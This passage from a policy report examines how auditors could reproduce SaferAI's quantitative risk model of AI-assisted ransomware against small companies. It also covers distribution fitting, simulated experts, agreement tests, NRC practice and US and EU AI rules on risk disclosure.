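The model represents AI capability using two sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. For each set, the model has a variable for the hardest task that an AI system can solve. The chance of breaking in, for instance, depends on the BountyBench variable, and the chance of spreading through the company's network depends on the Cybench variable. Experts estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and all easier ones.

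A program then fits a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1, to each estimate of a probability, and a PERT distribution to each estimate of a quantity. A PERT distribution has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, and its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6. For each Monte Carlo draw, the program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values.

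### What the paper contains

| What an auditor needs | What Murray and colleagues give for the small-company model |
|---|---|
| Baseline inputs without AI | All values, with sources and reasoning |
| Link between benchmarks and factors | The benchmark for each factor, with a reason |
| Experts' answers | Summaries of their arguments, but not each expert's numbers |
| Fitted distributions | The types of distribution, but not the fitting rule or parameters |
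| Results with AI | Percentiles for all simulated experts together, at two levels of AI capability |
| Number of draws | 100,000 |
| Random seed | Not stated |
| Model file | A picture of the network |

The paper briefly describes the other eight models and charts their results. Murray and colleagues promised to release the experts' reasoning, the prompts and code for simulated experts, and an interactive display of the results. SaferAI also said it would publish all nine models in full. The file format would matter because neither BIF nor Open-PSA has a standard place for everything in these models.

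The missing seed is the least important gap. With 100,000 draws, chance should move most of the reported percentiles by only about 1%.

### Rebuilding the baseline

The baseline describes attacks without useful help from AI. Two preparatory steps have a probability of 100% and are left out of the table.

| Factor | 5th percentile | Best guess | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
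| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Mapping the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping contact with the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Sending the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
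| Encrypting the company's files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

Multiplying the nine best guesses for the steps gives 0.0639, which matches the 6.4% that Murray and colleagues report. Ten gangs with 200 attempts each would succeed about 128 times a year, causing $104 million in damage at $815,000 per success. Murray and colleagues got $102 million because they rounded the damage per success to $0.8 million. The match is excellent by the standards of the nuclear comparisons.

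The documents also contain enough detail to show where another analyst might choose differently. To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues start with 700 ransomware affiliates and narrow them down by size, target and method. At one step they need the share of gangs that both steal and encrypt data. Their sources give figures from 30% to 96%, which measure overlapping but different things, and they choose 40% because it is the most directly usable. An auditor who preferred the 83% from another cited source would get 19 gangs instead of ten, and about $200 million a year.

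One of the estimates behind the number of attempts is slightly inconsistent with the success rate that Murray and colleagues calculate later. It assumes three or four successes per gang member per year and a success rate of about 10%, which gives 350 attempts for a gang of ten. The later rate, 6.4%, would give about 550. Correcting the rate might not change their choice of 200, because they put more trust in an estimate based on how many attacks a gang has time for. But an auditor who received a file containing only the number 200 would not learn that this input depends on another.

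Reviewers can catch errors in this kind of document. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI's companion paper, describes a test in which the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three errors, and deliberate falsifications may be easier to spot than honest mistakes.

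### Why the distributions are harder to rebuild

The hand calculation uses only the best guesses. To repeat the simulation, an auditor has to turn each row of the table into a distribution, but for several rows no distribution of the required type fits all three numbers.

The chance of running malicious code has a best guess of 50% and a range from 20% to 90%. No beta distribution fits all three numbers, because one whose most likely value is 50% is symmetric, so if its 5th percentile is 20%, its 95th must be 80%. If the program keeps the most likely value at 50%, the mean is also 50%. If it matches the two outer percentiles, the mean is about 57% and the most likely value is about 63%. This choice alone changes the expected yearly damage by 14%. The row for keeping contact with the malware is also impossible to match exactly, because its 95th percentile is 100% and no probability can be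 higher than that.

The number of gangs doesn't fit either. Murray and colleagues require the minimum of a PERT distribution to be above zero. With a most likely value of 10 and a 95th percentile of 40, the 5th percentile then can't be lower than about 2.9, but the table gives it as 1.

Murray and colleagues say that they fitted the distributions numerically but not how they weighed such conflicts. An auditor can try several rules and report the range of results. This is a reasonable substitute for the missing rule, but it can't show whether the original program worked correctly.

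The shape of the distributions matters because their means can be far above the best guesses. The closest PERT distribution for the number of gangs has a mean of about 18, and the closest one for attempts has a mean of about 260. Using these two means and leaving everything else at the best guess raises the yearly damage from $104 million to about $250 million. An auditor who expected the simulation to average $102 million would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

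Murray and colleagues also don't say how they handled the probability outside the human experts' ranges. Each expert gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. Suppose an expert is 80% confident that a probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The mean depends on how the remaining 20% is divided. With a normal distribution, for simplicity, putting 10% on each side gives a mean of 0.40, while putting 5% below and 15% above gives 0.445. An equal split is the obvious guess, but the paper could have stated the split in one sentence.

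### Keeping each expert's answers together

Even exact percentiles for each factor would not be enough to reproduce the results, because the simulation draws all the factors from one expert at a time. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.2 and 10 attacks, and another gives 0.6 and 30. Multiplying each expert's own answers gives 2 and 18, with a mean of 10. Pooling each factor across the experts first gives a mean of 0.4 × 20 = 8.

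If the first expert had instead combined 0.2 with 30 attacks, and the second 0.6 with 10, both products would be 6, but the pooled averages would still be 0.4 and 20. So someone with only the pooled figures can't tell whether the right answer is 10 or 6.

The effect grows with the number of factors. If one expert is 50% above the average on all four main factors and another is 50% below it, keeping each expert's answers together gives a mean about 2.6 times as high as pooling the answers for each factor separately. This pattern is plausible because an expert who thinks AI is very useful to attackers will probably give high estimates for every factor.

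*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes both approaches. Its section on simulated experts describes taking the simple average of five estimates for each factor, while its section on combining the factors describes drawing from one expert at a time, as Murray and colleagues do. An auditor who followed the first description would get 8 in the example instead of 10.

The missing data would fit in a small spreadsheet. In the final round, nine human experts each estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability and gave four numbers each time, for a total of 1,800 numbers. Developers could publish a table like this without naming the experts.

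It would also show how much the odd answers affect the results. Murray and colleagues mention one expert who gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently ignoring it, and another who gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty. They don't say whether they removed these answers. If they kept them, each of these experts accounts for one ninth of the draws.

### The results with AI

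Murray and colleagues report percentiles for the simulated experts at two levels of AI capability. "State of the art" means the best AI systems of autumn 2025, and "saturated" means an AI system that can solve all the test tasks.

| Total damage per year | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

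The $103 million is close to the baseline's $102 million, but this doesn't mean that the AI of 2025 added nothing, because the first figure is the most likely value of a simulated total and the second is a product of best guesses. The two can differ widely when a distribution is skewed. At the state-of-the-art level, for example, multiplying the most likely values of the steps gives a success probability of 0.11, while the most likely value of the simulated product is 0.016. The table doesn't include simulated results for the baseline, so an auditor can't make the right comparison from it.

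The meaning of "ransom" also seems to change between the baseline and the state-of-the-art level. The baseline figure of $165,000 is an average over all successful attacks, assuming that 30% of victims pay $550,000. At the state-of-the-art level, the most likely ransom is $627,000, and the chance of payment, about 34%, is a separate factor. The figure almost quadruples, although the amount from victims who pay rises by only 14%. This reading is an inference, but the totals support it. The yearly damage from ransoms is roughly a quarter of the damage from recovery costs, which makes sense only if the program multiplies the ransom by the chance of payment. An auditor who left out that factor would overestimate the damage per attack by about 45%.

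Two other rows look swapped. Murray and colleagues didn't ask for new estimates of factors with a baseline of at least 85%, so "mapping the network" (baseline 95%) and "sending the data out" (baseline 90%) should have kept their old ranges. But the first now has a 95th percentile of 88% and the second has one of 97%, so each fits the other's baseline better. A swap wouldn't change the total, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, but it would mislead anyone using the table to decide which step to defend.

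### From benchmark scores to model inputs

An auditor who wants to update the model needs to turn a benchmark result into "the hardest task the AI can solve", which is difficult because AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. For BountyBench, Murray and colleagues rank 47 tasks from easiest to hardest and add up the ranks of those a system has solved. The best system they knew of had solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. They treat that system as able to solve the first 14 tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including 15 would exceed 113.

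The rule is clear enough to repeat, but it has strange consequences, such as counting a system that solved only the hardest task as able to solve the nine easiest.

Applying the rule to the human experts' model reveals a mistake. The experts worked with only five BountyBench tasks, so the auditor has to choose the hardest of these that ranks no higher than 14. Murray and colleagues choose a task from the program LibreChat and give its rank as 13. But in their list, the task that the experts assessed is number 16, and number 13 is a different flaw in the same program. Under the rule, the right choice is task 3, which is much easier. Murray and colleagues therefore credit the AI with more ability than the rule allows, which probably makes the human experts' estimate for 2025 too high.

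The state-of-the-art setting was already somewhat old when the paper appeared. For BountyBench, it used a result from OpenAI's o3 because the public leaderboard had no results for newer systems. For Cybench, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the 37 tasks attempted. The label is clearly out of date as of December 2026, and the saturated setting may describe current systems better. An auditor should enter new scores before using either figure. Once AI systems can solve every task in both sets, the model's estimates cannot reflect more progress until someone chooses harder tasks and asks the experts again.

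### When simulated experts replaced people

Murray and colleagues approached 43 human experts, and the nine who took part assessed only the small-company ransomware model. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated AI's effect by answering as five invented specialists. A human expert then reviewed these estimates for plausibility.

Human and simulated experts both estimated only one of the models. On that model, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average and by at most 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk could differ between the two groups by more than a factor of ten.

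These findings are consistent because the model multiplies its factors. If the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage are each 54% lower, their product is about a tenth as large. Small differences in probabilities also compound, so if five steps are each 6% less likely, the whole attack is 27% less likely. Individual factors can therefore look similar even when the totals differ greatly.

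The totals at the state-of-the-art level aren't fully comparable, because the human experts' model used an easier Cybench task (which the fastest human team solved in 11 minutes) than the simulated experts' model (43 minutes). But the human experts also gave much higher totals at the saturated level, where both groups considered the same tasks. The difference in tasks therefore can't explain the whole gap.

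Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts are closer to the truth. The human experts may overestimate how much AI can help criminals. But a developer who switched from human to simulated experts could report a much lower risk without changing the AI system, so an auditor should check who supplied the numbers before comparing two reports.

Simulated experts can also lower the result by giving ranges that are too narrow and symmetric. In two of the nine models, on espionage and on ransomware against large companies, the AI of 2025 appears to *reduce* the expected damage. This is partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would sometimes hinder the attackers, and partly because they often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. If they kept ten gangs as the best guess in the small-company model but made the range symmetric, the mean would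 fall from about 18 to 10, a drop of 45%.

Repeating the simulated estimates also has obstacles, even though it doesn't require reconvening nine people. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the language model's answers, to 1.0, so a second run will give different numbers. One of the published descriptions of the specialists is headed "Security Software Developer" but describes a compliance officer. A company can also withdraw an old language model at any time, and an auditor could then only re-estimate the inputs with a newer one. Developers who use simulated experts should therefore save every answer.

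### Other AI risk models

Few other models exist to compare with SaferAI's. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also points out this shortage, and models how AI could help attackers develop worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios covers such worms, so the two projects can't be used to check each other.

Other researchers avoid precise figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts probabilities and harms into broad bands, some of which span a factor of ten. Two teams would agree more often with these bands, partly because the bands hide differences between their estimates. If one band ends at $10 million and the next at $100 million, estimates of $11 million and $90 million count as agreement, while estimates of $9 million and $11 million do not.

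Developers' safety frameworks offer even less to recompute. According to the SaferAI paper, they set thresholds for what an AI system can do, not for the harm that might follow, so they contain no yearly risk figure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, tells companies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to set out the sequence of steps in an attack and to state their key assumptions and variables. This would help an auditor rebuild a model's logic, but a company could do both without giving a single probability, which would leave the auditor with no result to check.

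### Is the choice of model the largest uncertainty?

Some critics think that the effort on individual factors misses the main problem. If experts agree about each step but disagree about the total damage, they must disagree about how the steps combine. Asking them only about the steps hides that disagreement, because someone else chose the model that combines the steps.

In the ransomware model, three experts could give identical answers about what AI does for an attacker today and still expect very different yearly damage. Suppose AI doubles the probability of a successful attack, from 6.4% to 12.8%. If nothing else changes, the yearly damage rises from $104 million to $208 million. If the higher profits lead gangs to make twice as many attempts, it rises to $417 million. If companies instead respond with better defences that bring the probability back down, it returns to $104 million.

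SaferAI's model treats the number of attempts as independent of the probability of success, and it leaves out new defences. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this omission and the constant changes in cyber crime. They expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do, which is a reason to leave out new defences in the short run but a weaker one over several years.

The case for detailed questions is that experts find them easier to reason about. Experts asked for a total may have quite different attacks in mind, and nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or understood the question differently. A model with explicit steps also shows where the risk comes from, which a defender needs to know. Adding links between the factors would make the model more realistic, but experts might estimate the extra numbers badly.

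*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives some support to each side. It says detailed questions are more self-contained and their answers easier to estimate, but a detailed model inevitably misses some ways an attack could happen, which experts might consider if asked about the overall outcome. It adds that experts may imagine different mechanisms for the same small step, so that their combined answers don't describe a coherent attack.

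The critics seem right about the size of the uncertainty, at least for forecasts in which attackers and defenders have time to react. That is a reason to keep the detailed questions and add others. SaferAI could also ask the same nine experts to estimate the total yearly damage directly. If their answers were far from the totals the model calculates from their detailed estimates, the difference would suggest that the model is missing something.

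## What should a developer hand over, and what would count as agreement?

Outsiders can't rerun SaferAI's ransomware simulation because the paper lacks each expert's answers and the rule for fitting distributions to them. A developer who expects an audit can save such details with almost no effort while building the risk model.

### The audit package

What the auditor needs depends on the level of requantification.

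| Item | Needed for | Where the developer can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model file, with any recovery rules | Rerun, transfer | An exchange format, or the tool's own format for features the exchange format lacks |
| Input values, with sources, dates and versions | All four levels | Values in the exchange file, the rest in a spreadsheet |
| Solver name, version, settings and number of draws | Rerun, transfer, rebuild | Optional fields in an Open-PSA report, or a settings file |
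| Random seed | Rerun | A settings file |
| The installed software | Rerun | A preserved software environment |
| Cut sets, or the distribution of each network variable | Transfer, rebuild | Cut sets in an Open-PSA report, network results in a spreadsheet |
| Test queries with known answers | Transfer, rebuild | A separate document |
| Description of the logic, boundaries and success criteria | Rebuild, re-estimate | A separate document |
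| Questions to experts and each expert's answers | Rerun and transfer if the simulation draws from them, re-estimate | A spreadsheet |

A preserved software environment is a copy of the solver with the operating system and libraries it needs, which the auditor can start on another computer. Without one, even a free solver may stop working, as happened with the official version of SCRAM. A commercial licence may forbid the developer from copying the solver, and the auditor then has to buy a licence or use the developer's computer. Published conversions between tools all needed some manual work, so a developer who supplies a converted file should also list every change made by hand.

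The auditor should finish a rebuild before opening the developer's file. In a re-estimate, the new experts should likewise answer before they see the developer's inputs, because otherwise their estimates may stay close to those inputs.

The auditor also needs to know that nobody has changed the file since the developer reported the result. The developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the file on the day it reports the result. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a different string. When the auditor receives the file, a matching hash shows that it is the original. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents unless they are simple enough for someone to guess and check each guess against the hash.

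### Test queries

A test query is a question for the solver, together with the correct answer. The headline figure is a poor test query on its own because it can miss a conversion error. If a converter swaps A1 (an exploit from an AI model) and B1 (access by phishing) in the five-event attack model, and every probability is 0.2, the result is still 0.30368 because the two events have symmetrical positions in the model.

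Unequal probabilities reveal the swap. If C, A1, A2, B1 and B2 have probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the correct answer is 0.204, but the model with the swapped events gives 0.242. A developer could supply a few such queries that together change every input.

The queries also need exact instructions. The NRC's guidance on analysing plant events has a section on whether to set an event to TRUE or to a probability of 1.0 in SAPHIRE. The choice can change the result. If A1 is TRUE, the attacker already has an exploit, and the minimal cut sets are C, B1 and B2. The min-cut upper bound is then 0.488, which equals the exact probability. If A1 stays in the model with a probability of 1.0, a solver that keeps the original five cut sets returns an upper bound of 0.528. A correct transfer could therefore look wrong if the query is worded only as "assume A1 has happened".

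### When do two results agree?

Two exact solvers should agree except for rounding error, which for a small model means at least the first ten digits. The developer should therefore supply more digits than a reader needs. If the developer reported only 0.30 for the attack model, the 0.2995 produced by the earlier typing error in A1 would also match.

Sampled results differ by chance, so the auditor has to compare the difference with the combined standard error, √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two runs. Suppose the developer gets 0.3085 for the attack model from 10,000 draws, and the auditor gets 0.2990 from 40,000. The standard errors are 0.0046 and 0.0023, which combine to 0.0051. The difference between the two results is 0.0095, about 1.8 times the combined standard error.

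Two correct runs differ by more than one combined standard error about 32% of the time, so a limit of one would reject many correct results. They differ by more than two about 5% of the time, which makes two a sensible limit for a single result. If the auditor compares 20 independent results, a correct program has a 61% chance of failing at least once with a limit of two, so a limit of three is better.

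A developer could also pass this test by using too few draws. With 100 draws each, the original attack model (0.304) and the single-seller version (0.386) would typically differ by only 1.2 combined standard errors, so the test would usually miss the difference in logic. The auditor should first decide what size of difference matters. With about 68,000 draws in each run, a difference of 0.01 equals four combined standard errors, so the test would rarely miss it.

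In the German flooding study, the 25% gap between the two means was only about 0.6 combined standard errors, by the earlier rough estimate of sampling error. The programs agreed by this test, but a mean that was 50% too high would probably have passed as well.

Approximate results need a stated bound on the error. For a fault tree without NOT gates, the sum of the cut set probabilities gives an upper limit, and subtracting from that sum the probability of each pair of cut sets occurring together gives a lower limit. For the attack model, the sum is 0.36 and the pairs add up to 0.0672, so the exact answer lies between 0.2928 and 0.36. An auditor's exact result of 0.30368 therefore agrees with the developer's 0.36, while 0.25 would not.

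A cutoff widens the range of possible exact answers. If the developer's solver kept only the insider cut set and discarded others with a total probability of 0.16, the exact answer could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.36. Without that total, the developer can't state an upper limit.

If the program divides variables into intervals, it can calculate the result twice, first rounding every value down to the bottom of its interval and then rounding every value up to the top. In the earlier example of the company that loses more than half its files, with eight intervals per variable, rounding down gives 0.094 and rounding up gives 0.203. The exact answer, 0.153, lies between them.

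No formula gives the right tolerance for a rebuilt or re-estimated model, because the differences come from people's judgement. The auditor can instead work out how much of the gap between the two results each cause explains, as the six nuclear teams did, and treat any unexplained part as a possible mistake.

### Would the decision change?

The auditor can check whether both results fall on the same side of the risk threshold, because a regulator cannot tell from a numerical tolerance whether a difference matters.

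Suppose a developer may release an AI model only if the yearly probability of a successful attack is below 0.26. The developer then adds the safeguard from the earlier example, which reduces A1 to zero. The table compares the developer's approximate results with the auditor's exact ones.

| | Developer | Auditor | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 0.36 (sum of cut sets) | 0.3037 | 18.5% | Both forbid release |
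| With the safeguard | 0.2627 (min-cut upper bound) | 0.2576 | 2% | Only the auditor's result permits release |

Only the smaller difference reverses the decision, and an auditor who accepted any difference below 5% would have missed it.

The auditor's exact result here supports releasing the AI model, but the inputs are not known precisely enough to rely on it. If the chance of buying an exploit (A2) is 0.21 instead of 0.20, the exact probability rises to 0.2605 and the decision reverses again. No expert can tell 0.20 from 0.21, so the risk model can't show which decision is right. The regulator needs a rule for such cases, for example that the developer has to show a margin below the threshold.

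Sampling near a threshold takes many draws for the same reason. It takes about 300,000 draws for the gap between the true value of 0.2576 and the threshold of 0.26 to equal three standard errors.

The test should cover every decision that depends on the model, not just the release decision, because models with similar totals can still lead to different choices about what to improve. This happened in the nuclear comparison of six models.

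### How the US nuclear regulator checks operators' figures

The NRC keeps its own Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models in SAPHIRE rather than relying on operators' files. Most operators use CAFTA. *Atomic Speedometers* (2015), from the antinuclear group NIRS, compares an operator's model to a car's speedometer and the NRC's to a police radar gun.

The NRC first completed 72 models covering all 103 reactors then in operation, and compared them with the operators' models during plant visits. Its fault trees are less detailed than the operators', and it normally uses industry-wide failure rates instead of each plant's own, which makes the comparison closest to a re-estimate. The two sets of models aren't fully independent, because the NRC took many of its success criteria from the operators.

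According to the NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013), about 80% of the agency's core damage frequencies were within a factor of two of the operators' figures. Most of the differences came from using industry averages instead of a plant's own data, but in some cases a few modelling assumptions caused large differences.

The plan sets no tolerance for deciding whose model is right. Analysts can compare the two models cut set by cut set and run sensitivity studies on differences in data or success criteria. The NRC also discusses its assumptions with operators. It sends them its significant analyses of events that could have led to an accident, and asks for their view when it rates an inspection finding above green, the lowest level of concern. Replacing a model's standard data with plant-specific data requires explicit approval. Experts who reviewed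 two of the models in 2009 considered them suitable for checking an operator's model and prompting questions about it, a more modest aim than producing the correct number.

The NRC also reruns its own models. When a contractor delivers a new version of a model, a project manager opens it in the correct version of SAPHIRE, solves it, and checks the core damage frequency against the documented value. The checklist also includes comparing the 50 most important cut sets and the 50 highest Birnbaum measures. An event's Birnbaum measure is how much the total would rise if the event went from impossible to certain. In the attack model, it is 0.870 for the insider and 0.230 for each of the other events. In the single-seller version, the measure for A1 is only 0.128, so comparing these measures would help the auditor find the changed logic.

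The NRC adopted these controls after its Inspector General found in 2006 that the agency had no formal, documented process for controlling changes to its models and software. The 2013 plan allows only one official model per plant at a time, requires a unique name for every variant, and keeps the old versions. Under the plan, an experienced outsider should also be able to reconstruct the main results from the documentation with reasonable effort. The NRC later expanded its SAPHIRE website to track requests for changes, and by August 2015 it had finished the most urgent improvements the reviewers had suggested.

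An AI regulator could copy the version control and the documentation standard almost unchanged. Maintaining independent risk models would be harder. The NRC can explain most of its differences with operators because it has industry-wide failure rates to compare with a plant's own, but nobody has such averages for AI misuse. According to the 2013 plan, the NRC also can't keep up with every change at more than 100 plants, and leading developers release new AI models every few months.

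### What AI rules require

None of the main AI rules in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires a quantitative risk model, an executable file or a rerun.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring a risk model. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to model each systemic risk, estimate its probability and severity, and report the results to the EU's AI Office. But the estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a company can comply by giving a label such as "moderate". The code also provides for outside evaluators, but they test the AI model and don't have to recalculate the risk.

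California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new AI model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They have to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but the law doesn't require an audit.

New York's RAISE Act lost most of its provisions for outside checks before it took effect. An early version, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, included a yearly independent audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) without the audit, but the act still required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. This clause resembled a requantification requirement, although it covered tests of the AI model, not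 risk calculations.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* then replaced the entire text and dropped the clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Hochul had found the original too vague and wanted to align it with California's law. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. It lets a state office add reporting requirements, so the office might be able to ask for more technical detail without a new law.

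The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, such as by publishing a framework and following it. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

| Rule | Risk information from developers | Independent check |
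|---|---|---|
| EU code (voluntary) | Estimates of probability and severity, which may be qualitative | Outside tests of the AI model, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Framework and summaries of assessments | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework and summaries of assessments | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework and machine-readable summaries of assessments | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |

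The machine-readable format requirement in Illinois applies only to the summaries, so a developer could comply with a data file that contains a few sentences and no probabilities.

The audit could still lead to a rerun, because the requirements it covers include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer publishes a yearly probability, an auditor could argue that checking it requires the risk model file. No court has tested this interpretation, and it would give developers a reason not to publish a probability.

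The three state laws set no threshold for the decision test either. They define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This sets a minimum harm but no minimum probability. The definition also covers cyber attacks only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's or user's control. The ransomware attacks on small companies in SaferAI's model, which human gangs carry out and which cause an average of $815,000 in damage each, would therefore fall outside the definition.

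### Who should see the risk model?

One option is to publish the whole package. Researchers financially independent of the developer could then look for errors, and several groups could try different solvers. Nuclear safety offers a limited precedent. The NRC has published reports on a detailed risk study of a real plant whose operator volunteered the information. But the information described the plant as it was in 2012, and the NRC changed some of it, so the study doesn't represent the plant's current risk.

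Publishing even the totals can be useful. NIRS could compare operators' core damage frequencies with the NRC's without having either model file.

The misuse objection is that attackers could use an attack model to decide where to concentrate their efforts. A list of Birnbaum measures, for example, ranks the steps that would help them most. Supporters of disclosure can reply that many of the steps are already public, as in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue that SaferAI used. This reply is fairly convincing for ordinary ransomware but much weaker for biological weapons, where the sequence of steps may itself be dangerous, and for estimates of how often a developer's safeguards fail.

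Developers could publish the model and redact the sensitive inputs, but a single redacted number is easy to recover. If the developer of the attack model hides only the probability of A1 and publishes the result of 0.30368, anyone can calculate the missing value:

(0.30368 − 0.2576) / 0.2304 = 0.2

Here 0.2576 is the result when A1 is impossible, and 0.2304 is A1's Birnbaum measure. Rounding the published result to 0.30 helps only a little, because A1's probability must still be between about 0.16 and 0.21. To hide an input properly, the developer has to redact several inputs or give the result as a wide range, and either makes the public version less useful for checking.

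Illinois has chosen to give auditors restricted access to unredacted material. Developers may require auditors to work on the premises and may forbid them to take notes or copy files. These restrictions protect trade secrets and attack details but still allow a rerun. A transfer is harder, because the auditor would have to install a second solver on the developer's premises, and the law doesn't say whether the developer must allow this. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, so at least some leading developers accept this kind of access.

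The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which is the obvious weakness. The law forbids the two from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the findings, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again next year. The state can't easily check the auditor's work either, because no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report (DLA Piper, 2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would improve on this by letting the state inspect the unredacted report and, from 2029, requiring auditors to have state accreditation.

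The most restrictive option is a written report without access to the model, as in California and New York. It burdens developers the least and reveals little to attackers or competitors. Some companies object even to this disclosure. NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued in its *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025) that the original RAISE Act would compel speech and so raise First Amendment concerns.

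One argument for written reports is the penalty for false statements, which reaches $1 million for a first violation in New York and Illinois, but all three state laws exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer who honestly trusted a faulty solver would probably not be punished, and others would be unlikely to find the fault without access to the model. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, California's expert group had recommended third-party audits, on the grounds that independent risk assessment helps align companies' incentives with the public interest.

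Giving auditors access to the model seems the best minimum, because with only a written report they could at most rebuild it, and full publication could help attackers. Developers could publish more where the risk of misuse is low. Even for a sensitive model, they could publish the file's hash, the solver's name and version, and the auditor's account of which levels of requantification succeeded and how closely the numbers agreed.
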